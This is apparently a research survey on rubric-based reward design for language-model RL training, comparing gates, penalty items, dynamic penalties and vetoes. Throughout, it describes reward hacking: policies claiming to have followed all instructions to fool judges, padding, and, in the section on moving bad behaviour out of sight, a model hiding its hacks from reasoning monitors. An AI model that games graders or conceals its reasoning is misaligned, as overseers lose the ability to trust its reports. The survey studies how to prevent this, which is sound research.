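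This experiment also comes closest to directly comparing a heavy weight with a gate. Without the gate, a correct answer earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.3, so correctness already outweighs everything else in the reward, but adding the gate still helped. The two rewards differ only in how they score wrong answers, and the difference is greatest when all eight responses in a group are wrong. The ungated reward then trains the policy to favor wrong answers that mention more of the right names.

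Lin and colleagues say the gate stops the policy from hacking the reward by listing names from the text without reasoning about them. Their training curves don't clearly support this. The ungated run ended with a higher total reward, partly because it also gives credit for wrong answers. But its rubric score was lower than the gated run's, and a policy that had learned to list names should have scored higher on the rubric. The curves fit a simpler explanation, which is that credit for wrong answers made the reward less informative about correctness.

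The gate did help limit length. Around step 120, many responses reached the 32,000-token limit before giving a final answer. The gate gave these responses no reward, however many names they mentioned, and the policy went back to shorter responses for a time.

In *H²R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) found a larger effect on a much smaller test. They trained models on math problems with three linked parts, the last of which usually asks for a proof. A judge compares the proof with a human-written solution and also rates the reasoning from 1 to 5. A correct proof earns a base reward of 0.6 plus a bonus for good reasoning, and an incorrect one earns nothing. This gate matters because the problem states the conclusion, so a policy could copy it and write invalid steps leading to it that look like a proof.

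With this hard gate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 45.65% of the test problems. It solved 41.30% with a soft gate, which gave some credit to incorrect proofs, and 39.13% when the two parts of the reward were simply added. But the dataset has only 151 problems, 105 for training and 46 for testing, so the highest and lowest scores differ by three problems.

Tu and colleagues also report how often an incorrect proof got a high reasoning score, which they call the rate of reward hacking. The rate was 34.2% without a gate, 18.7% with the soft gate and 0% with the hard gate. The exact zero suggests that they counted only scores that reach the reward, in which case a hard gate guarantees a rate of zero.

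### A gate that ended hacking in practice

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a case where a summed reward clearly failed. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions by searching a document collection. The model earned points for word overlap with the correct answer (F1) and for using what it had retrieved, and it lost points for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. The reward was the sum of these five parts.

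At step 500, the model gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of test questions. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50, but its accuracy had dropped to 19.9%. Training broke down at step 1,302, when responses became extremely long. Verma doubled the length limit, and training broke down again at step 1,416. Verma concludes that changing the weights would not have fixed the problem, because some combination of the other parts would still earn reward without a correct answer.

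The solution was to multiply the other parts by a number that depends on correctness:

$$R=F_1+F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\times(\text{the other four parts})$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The multiplier is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match. Unlike a hard gate, it also distinguishes an almost correct answer from a useless one. Verma reports that the hacking stopped.

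The gate's contribution to the improvement is uncertain. In a later comparison, a run without the gate got worse but did not collapse, so other changes to the training may have prevented the collapse. Two evaluations of the best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the discrepancy.

The formula's multiplier applies to penalties as well as rewards, so an agent with a wrong answer loses nothing for repeating the same search twenty times. For agents that operate websites, Verma recommends keeping safety and validity checks outside the gate. A gate on the referral in the fever rubric has the same weakness, because a response that misses the referral already scores zero and loses no more points for recommending aspirin.

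### Essential and additional items

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* applies a gate to full rubrics for questions about images. Each rubric separates essential items, which any sound answer must satisfy, from additional ones, such as intermediate steps or relevant details. Each item also has a weight from 1 to 3, but responses that fail the gate get no reward, so the weights matter only among those that pass.

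The method makes the gate's verdicts more reliable than those of an ordinary judge. For about 61% of items, a language model only extracts a value from the response, such as a number or a position in the image, and a program compares it with the correct one. The model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy it. In a test on held-out responses, 95.0% of item verdicts were right. The rubrics are also short, with about three items each, which helps because a gate needs several verdicts to be right at once. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of satisfied items, independently, a gate with three essential items rejects 14% of good responses.

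The gate is also less strict than it looks, because the method first rescales each item's scores within the group. If all responses fail an essential item but some come closer than others, rescaling raises the best one to exactly 0.5, which counts as partly satisfied. The gate allows one partly satisfied essential item, so that response can pass and the group still provides a training signal. Rescaling doesn't help when every response scores 0 on the item.

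Across 15 image benchmarks, policies trained this way on three different datasets averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for policies rewarded only for a correct final answer. Most of these benchmarks test for correct answers, so the gains probably don't come from getting better at satisfying rubrics. But the method changes the items, the judge, the rescaling and the aggregation all at once, and the researchers report no run without the gate, so we don't know how much the gate contributed.

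### What a closed gate costs

A gate can stop a policy from learning if too few responses pass it. Suppose each of the $G$ responses in a group passes independently with probability $p$. The chance that all of them fail is

$$P(\text{all fail})=(1-p)^G$$

With $p=0.05$ and $G=8$, this is $0.95^8$, or 66%, so about two thirds of groups teach the policy nothing.

A group in which one response passes teaches the policy something, but nothing about the quality of the response beyond the gate. If that response earns $r$ and the other seven earn 0, the mean is $r/8$ and the standard deviation is $r\sqrt{7}/8$. Its advantage is therefore

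$$\frac{r-r/8}{r\sqrt{7}/8}=\sqrt{7}\approx 2.65$$

whatever the value of $r$. A response that satisfies every item gets the same push as one that barely passes. Non-essential items affect the update only when at least two responses pass.

| Chance that a response passes | All eight fail | Exactly one passes | Two or more pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 28% | 6% |
| 25% | 10% | 27% | 63% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 96.5% |

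At a pass rate of 5%, the policy learns about the rest of the rubric from only 6% of its groups. Because prompts differ in difficulty, the share of groups with no passing response is usually higher than the average pass rate suggests. If the pass rate is 10% on half the prompts and zero on the other half, the average is still 5%, but 72% of groups have no passing response. Sampling more responses per prompt helps slowly. At a uniform 5% pass rate, all 16 responses to a prompt fail 44% of the time, and it takes 45 responses to have a 90% chance that at least one passes.

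A weighted sum would still produce an update in these groups, but in the fever example it would favor the response with the most pieces of minor advice. Learning nothing may be better, but it uses compute and doesn't bring the policy closer to making the referral. Verma warns that a gate can't fix a task on which almost every answer is wrong, and suggests training on example answers first, giving partial credit for correctness, or starting with easier prompts.

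Tu and colleagues made success more common in another way. During training, they gave the policy the solutions to the first two parts of each math problem, so it only had to solve the third. They removed these hints for testing, but their hard gate may have worked partly because of them.

### Gates between individual items

A gate can control only part of the reward. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* proposes GEAR, a method that reduces the credit for an item when the items it depends on fail. This is meant to reduce false credit, which is points for an item that has little value without another. For example, a response might earn points for advice on what to bring to the emergency department without referring the user there.

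Before training, a language model reads the prompt and the rubric and links "parent" items to the "child" items that depend on them. Each of the three types of link has a retention factor, which is the share of the child's credit that remains if the parent certainly fails.

| Type of link | Retention factor | Example from the instructions for drawing links |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | 0.6 | Suggesting a muscle strain → recommending warm compresses |
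| Strong prerequisite | 0.2 | Explaining that a potassium level is normal → concluding that low potassium is an unlikely cause |
| Activation | 0 | Mentioning that the patient is pregnant → recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy (a penalty item) |

The judge gives each item a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, which GEAR treats as the probability that the item holds. The adjusted score is

$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\bigl(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

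where the product covers all parents $j$ of item $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the retention factor of the link. An item without parents keeps its original score. The reward is then the usual weighted sum, with adjusted scores in place of the original ones.

Suppose the judge gives the item on what to bring 0.9 and the referral 0.1, and the two are strongly linked. GEAR adjusts the first item's score to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 0.252. An ordinary sum would count the full 0.9, and a hard gate would count 0. GEAR's soft gate is also less sensitive to small changes in the judge's scores. If the referral's score rises from 0.49 to 0.51, a hard gate with a threshold of 0.5 raises the first item's score from 0 to 0.9, while GEAR raises it from 0.533 to 0.547.

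The activation example shows a flaw in this approach. A response that recommends the unsafe drug without mentioning the pregnancy would escape the penalty, even though the patient is still pregnant, because the penalty's parent item fails and the retention factor is 0. A policy trained on such a rubric could avoid the penalty by not mentioning the pregnancy. This type of link is safe only if the parent item describes the situation rather than something the response may leave out.

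In the experiments, policies were trained with GRPO on medical, writing and legal prompts, with groups of eight responses and Qwen3-8B as the training judge. Hard gates used the same links between items as GEAR but withheld all of a child item's credit if its parent item failed. Each score is an average over three training runs.

| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | PLawBench | Average, Qwen2.5-7B | Average, Llama 3.1 8B |
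|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Soft gates (GEAR) | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates scored below the weighted sum on every benchmark with both policies, and GEAR scored above it. The ranking was the same when GPT-4.1, Gemini and a dedicated writing judge scored the responses instead of Qwen3-32B. GEAR's advantage depended on how its links were arranged, since with randomly rearranged links it averaged 65.6, slightly below the weighted sum.

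Two more results suggest that strictness alone isn't why hard gates performed poorly. In one run, the researchers wrote the parent's condition into the text of the child item and used an ordinary sum. The child then earned credit only if that condition also held, much as with a hard gate, yet the Qwen policy averaged 69.9. In another test, they made GEAR's links much stricter, so that a strong link kept only 0.16% of the credit when its parent failed. That version averaged 68.0, still above the ordinary sum without the added conditions. Unlike these two versions, hard gates round the judge's scores to pass or fail before applying the links, so an uncertain verdict on one item can remove the credit for several others.

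### Does GEAR's leakage measure show less hacking?

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* also reports that GEAR cut "leakage" by 96.5%, from 0.0922 with the weighted sum to 0.0032. Hard gates cut it to 0. Leakage is the average credit that a child item keeps across links where the judge gave the child at least 0.5 and the parent less than 0.5. That credit is the child's share of the rubric's weight multiplied by the score it still contributes.

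This measure isn't independent of the method. It uses the same judge scores and links as the reward, and GEAR reduces a child's score in exactly the cases that the measure selects. Hard gates score 0 on it by definition. The paper's appendix describes the measure as a check on how the aggregation behaves, not on whether the verdicts or links are correct.

A companion measure is the share of a child's credit that survives on links where both items passed. Hard gates kept only 19% and GEAR 27%. The hard-gate figure is surprisingly low, since a gate should leave a child's credit alone when its parent passes. Other failed items further up the chain could explain some of the loss. The average HealthBench rubric has 10.9 links among 11.5 items, so wrongly marking one item as failed can affect many others.

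Evidence from human annotators is more useful. On 300 cases that people had labelled before seeing the methods' outputs, GEAR reduced leakage from 0.082 to 0.010 and kept 65% of deserved credit, compared with 23% for hard gates. This shows that the soft gates assign credit more sensibly, but it doesn't show that a policy trained on them exploits the judge less. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs, people preferred the GEAR policy's response in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. They judged how well the responses fit the rubric, not whether the medical or legal content was correct.

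### Why hard gates helped in some studies and hurt in another

Three studies compared a hard gate with an ungated version of the same reward, and they differ in several ways at once.

| Task | What the gate withholds | How the judge checks the condition | What the test measures | Effect of the hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about long texts | Credit for naming the right entities | Against a known short answer | Mostly correct answers | +1.9 |
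| Linked math problems | Credit for good reasoning | Against a reference proof | Valid proofs | +6.5 |
| Medicine, writing and law | Credit for each dependent item | With a score for each rubric item | Overall rubric score | −2.4 |

Judge noise is the most likely reason for the different results. The two successful gates each depend on one verdict, which the judge reaches by comparing the response with a known solution. In the GEAR experiments, a small judge model with 8 billion parameters had to decide many open-ended items, and it had also drawn the links. Human annotators checked 180 of these links and considered 91.7% valid, so some gates withheld credit for no good reason.

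How gates compare with weights also depends on how the trained policy is evaluated. A gate on correctness trains the policy for what a test of correct answers measures. But on a benchmark that adds up rubric items, a response can earn points for items that the gate left unrewarded in training. This puts hard gates at a disadvantage, but it can't explain why GEAR beat the weighted sum on the same benchmarks, since GEAR also withholds some of that credit.

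Task difficulty probably explains less of the gap. In the GEAR experiments, parent items still earned their own points under hard gates, so a failed parent didn't reduce the whole reward to zero. Groups without a training signal should have been much rarer than with a gate on the full reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used item groups, which helped in medicine. Its scoring is also strict within each group, but a failure in one group doesn't affect the credit from the others.

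No study has varied only the judge's accuracy while keeping the gate the same, but arithmetic shows why accuracy matters so much for an item that the policy rarely satisfies. Suppose 5% of responses truly satisfy the item, and the judge wrongly passes 5% of the rest. Then 4.75% of all responses pass wrongly, alongside the 5% that satisfy the item, so nearly half of the responses that pass lack the essential content. If the judge wrongly passes 20% of the rest, that share rises to 79%. When a response that lacks the content is the only one in its group to pass, it gets the full advantage of 2.65.

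A designer can estimate both risks before training by sampling responses from the untrained policy and having a stronger judge check the essential item. If few responses satisfy it, the gate will leave many groups without a signal. If the training judge passes many responses that the stronger judge fails, the gate will reinforce the training judge's mistakes. For the referral in the fever example, the second risk seems greater. Even a small model often mentions doctors when a parent asks about a sick baby, and a lenient judge may accept a remark that fevers can be serious as advice to get urgent care. With a gate, a response containing that remark could then earn up to 12 points, while the weighted sum would give the remark 5.

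## Do penalty items for bad behaviour reduce exploitation?

A gate can withhold credit until a response contains the referral to urgent care, but it doesn't affect what else the response contains. If every item in the rubric is a presence item, extra text such as invented facts about infant immunity can earn points but can't lose any, unless it confuses the judge. A penalty item deducts points for such additions.

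The size of the price depends on the judge. Suppose a penalty item is worth $w$ points. Let $d$ be the chance that the judge flags the bad behaviour when it is present, and $a$ the chance that it flags the behaviour when it is absent. On average, misbehaving then costs

$$(d-a)\,w$$

points. With invented but plausible rates of $d=0.95$ and $a=0.02$, recommending aspirin costs 3.7 of the nominal 4 points. A 4-point item against false claims may do much less. A small judge that doesn't know the facts might have $d=0.4$ and $a=0.25$, which makes the price 0.6 points. A false paragraph that also satisfies a one-point item would still pay.

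Penalty items should therefore work best against behaviour that is visible in the text. Self-praise is a good candidate, since Wang and colleagues' judge could identify it once a prompt described it. Padding is harder to penalize, because the judge has to decide how much text is too much. False claims are the hardest, because detecting them requires knowledge of the facts.

### Deducting points or giving credit for avoidance

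A weighted sum can include a penalty item in two ways. It can deduct the item's points when the response shows the bad behaviour and divide by the total of the positive weights, or it can award the points when the response avoids the behaviour and divide by the total of all the weights. In the fever rubric, the first method divides by 12 and the second by 16.

| Response | Deduction | Credit for avoidance |
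|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 4/16 |
| Recommends aspirin and nothing else | 0 (raised from −4/12) | 0 |
| Only the referral (A) | 5/12 | 9/16 |
| A and B | 7/12 | 11/16 |
| A to G, plus aspirin | 8/12 | 12/16 |

Giving an empty answer a quarter of the points looks like a serious flaw, but it usually makes no difference to training with GRPO. Let $W^{-}$ be the total weight of the penalty items, without minus signs. As long as no score falls below zero,

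$$R_{\text{credit}}=\frac{W^{+}R_{\text{deduct}}+W^{-}}{W^{+}+W^{-}}$$

For any one prompt, the second reward is the first one scaled down and shifted by constants. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels both changes, so every response gets the same advantage under both rewards.

Deducting points for bad behaviour differs from giving credit for avoiding it when the deduction version raises negative totals to zero. An empty response and one that only recommends aspirin then both score zero, so the recommendation isn't penalised. If a response earns 2 points for asking about the temperature and other symptoms, adding aspirin lowers its score by 2 points, whereas it would lose the full 4 under credit for avoidance. The floor weakens penalties most for responses that earn few points, which are common early in training or on hard prompts.

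The free credit does matter when someone reads the score as a measure of quality. EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a short-story benchmark, has a judge score each story on 22 criteria and inverts the nine negative ones before averaging. A story given the lowest score on every criterion would get 9/22 of the maximum, or 41 out of 100.

Conjunctive groups like those in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* can remove the free credit. If the referral and the aspirin item form a group worth 9 points, an empty response earns none of those points. A group that contained only penalty items would still give an empty response free credit.

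### When "met" means the opposite

A rubric writer can word the same penalty as "The response recommends aspirin" or as "The response does not recommend aspirin". A verdict of "met" indicates the bad behaviour only under the first wording. If the formula is written for the first wording but the item uses the second, a response that satisfies A to G without recommending aspirin scores 8/12. Adding the aspirin recommendation raises the score to 12/12, so training would teach the policy to recommend aspirin.

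The judge can make the same mistake even when the formula is right. If it reverses a share $e$ of its verdicts on an item, then $d=1-e$ and $a=e$, and the average penalty becomes $(1-2e)w$. The penalty for aspirin is 3.2 points at $e=0.1$ and zero at $e=0.5$. The average can hide the worst cases. A judge that misreads one item in ten for every response applies the full penalty on nine prompts and rewards the bad behaviour on the tenth.

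Published rubrics and formulas differ on when a penalty item counts as met. Gunjal and colleagues count a pitfall item as met when the response avoids the mistake, but the formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is written for items that are met when the response makes it. That study's science runs used rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues, some of them with negative weights, so the wording of each item determines which reading is correct.

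*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also deducts points when a pitfall item is "satisfied". A simple check is to grade two responses that are identical except that one clearly contains the bad behaviour, and confirm that it gets the lower reward.

The instructions that Gunjal and colleagues gave their rubric-writing model define pitfalls as "Common mistakes or omissions", which mixes things a response should leave out with things it should include. A pitfall item about forgetting to ask for the baby's temperature is of the second kind, so it rewards extra text, as item B does, and does not discourage padding.

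### Penalty items in rubric training

The boldest claim for penalty items comes from He and colleagues. Early in their instruction-following experiments, the model began to state in its responses that it had followed all instructions, which misled the judge into giving full marks. They added two items to every rubric, one for whether the response is clean (no artifacts such as long self-evaluations) and one for whether it is complete (no cut-off last sentence). A "yes" is good for both, which avoids the polarity problem. Because their reward is all-or-nothing, a response that fails either item gets no reward.

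He and colleagues write that these items "fully address this issue", but give no figures. They support the claim with what they call a qualitative analysis of a run without the two items, and show one pair of responses. The prompt asks for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The policy trained with the items wrote five jokes, while the one trained without them added a note after most jokes listing the requirements it met, announced a revision of the second joke, and then repeated the whole set several times. The responses differ sharply, but one pair can't show how often either policy behaved this way.

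A better judge may also have contributed. He et al. fine-tuned their judge on human verdicts, which raised its F1 agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728. When they trained a policy with the original judge, it ended one response, an invitation to a dragon-themed party, with a long series of rewrites meant to fix the number of exclamation points. They don't say whether that run included the two items. If it did, the items weren't enough to stop the behaviour under a weak judge.

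Xie and colleagues report results for accuracy but not for exploitation. They trained models on math problems using three kinds of rubric item: "suggest" items for sound standard reasoning, pitfall items for known errors, and bonus items for unusual insight. The judge links each item to one step of the solution, and only that step is rewarded or penalized. By contrast, ordinary GRPO's penalty for one bad step lowers the probability of the whole response, including its correct steps.

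| Item types used in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Bonus only | 70.89 |
| Suggest only | 71.39 |
| Pitfall only | 71.97 |
| All three | 72.53 |

When each item type was used alone, pitfall items did best, but only by 0.6 points, and this comparison doesn't measure what they add to a rubric that already has the other types. The full method also reduced one form of exploitation. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, a policy trained on ordinary rubric scores kept rewriting and rechecking its own steps in 48.1% of responses, often without finishing. With the full method, the share was 26.5%. Xie and colleagues attribute the reduction to assigning credit by step, and the method also keeps the reward for a correct answer separate from the rubric score, so the pitfall items may have contributed little.

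Earlier results are mixed. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall items made no difference to HealthBench scores. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, removing the failure clauses, which also describe bad behaviour, lowered appropriateness. But failure clauses void a whole group, so their effect may differ from that of an item that subtracts a few points. Neither study measured how much undeserved credit the judge gave with and without the penalties.

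### Writing penalties during training

The strongest evidence that penalties can reduce exploitation comes from training without a rubric. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used a preference reward model, which learns from pairs of responses which one people prefer and gives each new response a single score. Their method, Dynalize, subtracts penalties from that score:

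$$R=S-\lambda\,(h_1+h_2+\dots+h_n)$$

Here $S$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of penalties currently on the list, and $h_j$ is 1 if a judge finds behaviour $j$ in the response and 0 if not. $\lambda$ is 0.5, so each violation subtracts half a point.

The penalty list changes as the policy changes. Every five steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, is given 32 recent responses from 16 prompts, along with their scores and whether each beat its group's average. It looks for flaws only in the above-average responses, because training already suppresses the others. It can add one penalty at a time, and only if the flaw appears in responses to at least two prompts. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled responses trigger it. A smaller model then checks every training response against the whole list in a single call.

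Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks. In clinical counseling, the policy wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, the policy wrote short stories. The researchers tested the counseling policies on MindEval, which rates simulated conversations from 1 to 6, and the writing policies on EQ-Bench. The late scores in the table are averages over steps 150 to 200.

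| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Late benchmark score | Late reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the policy trained without penalties ended with the higher reward-model score and the lower benchmark score. This pattern is better evidence of reduced exploitation than a benchmark gain alone, because the penalties lowered the score that the policy had been exploiting.

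Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until the list included a penalty that explicitly covered such openings. The reward model evidently kept giving these replies higher scores, and the other penalties did not stop the growth.

Starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but it becomes a problem when most replies do it. A judge that sees one reply at a time can't measure how common a habit is, so the penalty has to apply to every instance, including the harmless ones. In creative writing, almost every story from the policy trained without penalties contained the word "galactic", which would be even harder to describe as a fault in a single story.

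GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, so it might have favored a policy trained to avoid the behavior it scores low. This doesn't explain the counseling result, because two other judges rated the same conversations and put the policy trained with penalties ahead by 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2. Baldo and colleagues report no such check for writing.

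About half of the counseling gain comes from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and free of templates. The policy trained with penalties led by 1.14 points on that criterion and by 0.19 to 0.35 on the other four. The penalties mostly removed verbal habits and improved clinical quality less. Shorter replies may account for some of the gain, since the policy trained without penalties wrote longer ones and the study didn't test a simple length penalty.

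### Would this work with a rubric?

Dynalize corrects a preference reward model, so applying its result to rubrics is an inference, but the mechanism could transfer easily. A designer could add the current penalties to every prompt's rubric, much as He and colleagues did with their two fixed items, and the training judge could check them along with the other items.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. A preference model can reward a habit such as "Okay" on every prompt, so one penalty covers all of them. A rubric judge gives much of its undeserved credit by passing half answers to compound items, and these mistakes differ from prompt to prompt. A penalty for mentioning a topic without dealing with it might help, but the same judge would have to detect what it has just overlooked. Dynalize's reward also has no floor, so every violation subtracts half a point however poor the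 response is. If a rubric score can't fall below zero, a penalty may not lower the score of a weak response.

*MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors during training to revise the wording of rubric items. It checks the revisions on both the original responses and altered versions of them, and changes the weights of groups of items, while keeping what the initial rubric was meant to require. Because it revises items of every kind and also changes how the policy earns credit, its results can't isolate the effect of penalties. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts.

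A fixed list takes less compute and keeps the reward stable, so developers can compare scores from different stages of training. An updated list can cover behaviour that nobody expected, but it needs a second model to write the penalties, and that model can then change the reward. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly. Baldo and colleagues could have trained a new policy with all 20 counseling penalties in place from the first step. If it had done as well as Dynalize, the benefit would come from having the right list rather than from updating it.

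### Nobody can list every way to go wrong

The basic objection to penalty items is that the rubric's writer has to anticipate each bad behaviour, and an answer can go wrong in countless ways. This helps explain why absence items carried only 8.6% of the weight in the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. *Rubric Dropout* treats hand-written penalties like those of He and colleagues as extra work for the rubric's writer, and proposes randomly leaving out rubric items during training instead.

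Penalty items are easier to write from actual mistakes. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 solve each math problem several times, separated the correct solutions from the flawed ones, and asked the model to write items that captured the difference. The pitfalls therefore come from errors GPT-5 made, and a policy with 8 billion parameters may fail in other ways. Dynalize avoids this problem by learning from the policy being trained, but it can respond to a bad behaviour only after it has appeared, and training keeps reinforcing that behaviour until the next update.

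A model that proposes penalties by reading answers will also miss flaws it doesn't recognize. GLM 5.2 can spot a repeated opening without knowing anything about therapy, but a wrong dose in fluent prose will pass unless the model reading it knows the right dose. Each proposed penalty also has to be checkable from that one answer. Penalties found this way will therefore tend to be about style, as most of Dynalize's were.

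### Several penalties for one fault

If two penalty items describe the same fault, a response loses points for it twice. Baldo and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a model compare each new penalty with the existing ones and reject it if they overlapped. They told the model to reject the new penalty when in doubt.

The final list suggests that this check isn't reliable. Four of the 20 counseling penalties, added at steps 25, 57, 162 and 177, are for explaining at length how an exercise or technique works. A reply that suggests slow breathing and spends three sentences on the nervous system could lose half a point for each of the four that is in force. The policy then has a strong incentive to give no explanation at all, even to a patient who would benefit from one. In the fever example, overlapping penalties for wordiness could take away more points than a reply gains by explaining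 why a fever is dangerous at two months.

Xie and colleagues limit the damage by dividing a total penalty of 1.0 equally among all pitfall items. A response that commits every listed error loses 1.0, whether the list has four items or forty. Duplicate items can still make the penalties uneven. With four distinct pitfalls, each carries a penalty of 0.25. If the rubric writer accidentally adds a duplicate of one, the penalty per item falls to 0.20, but the duplicated fault is penalized 0.40, twice as much as any other. A long list also makes the penalty for each error small. With 40 pitfalls, a serious mistake deducts only 0.025, the same as a trivial one.

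### Moving bad behaviour out of sight

A penalty lowers the reward for behaviour that the judge detects, so the policy can avoid it by behaving better or by becoming harder to catch. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety card for the model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

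That run was small and did not use a rubric, but penalty items create the same incentive. If an item penalises announcing that all instructions were followed, the model might instead write section headings that repeat the instructions word for word. The judge would no longer flag the response, but the headings might still lead it to pass items whose content is missing.

Baldo and colleagues found some evidence that when known biases are removed from a reward model, policies exploit others instead. They retrained their counseling reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs, in which the preferred response avoided every penalized behaviour and the other showed at least one. A policy trained with the new reward model still raised its score while its MindEval result declined, and the flaws that GLM 5.2 found this time were mostly different.

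In the main counseling run, GLM 5.2 was still adding penalties at step 187 of 200. The policy may have kept finding new tricks. GLM 5.2 may also have still been working through old ones, since it could add only one penalty at a time, or describing the same habits in new words. The number of penalties can't distinguish these explanations. Grading saved responses from early in training against the late penalties would help, because a trick that was already common at step 20 can't be a reaction to penalties added afterwards.

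## Should a violated penalty item subtract points or void the reward?

In the fever example, a response that satisfies every positive item but also recommends aspirin scores zero under a veto. With a 4-point deduction, it still outscores the short, safe response that satisfies only A and B.

The table shows what GRPO does with these two responses when the group also contains two others, one with only the referral and one with only the five pieces of minor advice.

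| Response | Score with deduction | Advantage | Score with veto | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to G, plus aspirin | 8/12 | +1.35 | 0 | −1.64 |
| A and B | 7/12 | +0.58 | 7/12 | +1.06 |
| Only the referral (A) | 5/12 | −0.96 | 5/12 | +0.29 |
| Only minor advice (C to G) | 5/12 | −0.96 | 5/12 | +0.29 |

With the deduction, the update reinforces the aspirin response most strongly, including the sentence about aspirin. The veto makes that response less likely instead. But the vetoed response also lowers the group's average reward, so the response with only minor advice now becomes more likely, even though it never tells the parent to get help.

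### When a deduction deters

A 4-point deduction can still teach the policy to drop the aspirin over many groups. Recommending aspirin earns nothing in this rubric, so the same response without it always scores 4 points more. The deduction fails when the violation itself helps to earn points. Let $g$ be the points that the violation brings in. With $w$, $d$ and $a$ again standing for the penalty's weight, the chance that the judge flags a real violation and the chance that it flags a clean response, the deduction deters on average only if

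$$(d-a)\,w>g$$

Suppose a policy adds a note claiming that it has covered all the standard advice, and a lenient judge then passes items C to G, worth 5 points in total. A 4-point penalty for such notes still leaves a net gain of 1 point, even if the judge flags every one. If the judge flags 80% of them and 5% of clean responses, the penalty has to exceed 6.7 points for the note to lower the average score.

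A veto takes away whatever the response would have earned. If the policy earns $B$ points without the violation, the veto deters when

$$(d-a)\,B>(1-d)\,g$$

With the same judge and the same 5-point note, a policy that honestly earns at least 1.4 points scores better without the note if a violation voids the reward. A policy that honestly earns nothing still has a reason to cheat, because it has no points for the veto to take away. The veto also fails when detection is poor. If the judge flags only 30% of the notes, a policy would have to earn more than 14 points honestly to do better without the note, and the rubric has only 12.

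When the reward can't fall below zero, a veto is the same as a very large deduction. Raising the aspirin penalty from 4 points to 12 would therefore act as a veto. All violating responses would then tie at zero, so a response that recommends aspirin would gain nothing by also telling the parent to see a doctor. A 13-point deduction with no floor would still put every violating response below every clean one, but it would also rank the violating responses by their other content. None of the systems described below uses this version.

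### What a violation cancels

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early veto for rubric training at Ant Group. If a response fails a critical check, such as one for reward hacking, it loses the reward from every other part of the rubric. The researchers wrote these checks after studying responses with suspiciously high rewards in their first training runs. They report that the checks prevented the reward spikes that had ruined earlier runs and so let them train for longer, but they give no figures for this benefit. Their final model gained 5.2 points on average across seven benchmarks, but this is little evidence of the veto's effect because the gain also reflects filtered prompts, training in stages and other changes to the reward.

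Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, apply a veto to questions about images. Half of the reward comes from the final answer and half from the positive rubric items:

$$R=v\,\bigl(0.5\,R_{\text{answer}}+0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}}\bigr)$$

Here $v$ is 0 if the judge confirms that the response made a mistake listed as a pitfall, and 1 otherwise. A correct answer that includes one listed hallucination therefore loses all credit for its content. If the call to the judge fails or the judge's output is unreadable, the response keeps its reward, so that technical faults don't void the reward for good answers.

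In Tian and colleagues' experiments, adding rubrics to a reward for correct answers raised the average of four benchmark scores from 66.25 to 67.74, or to 68.04 when the rubric credit applied to particular parts of the response. They didn't compare the veto with a deduction, so we don't know how much of this gain came from the veto.

### A veto compared with averaging

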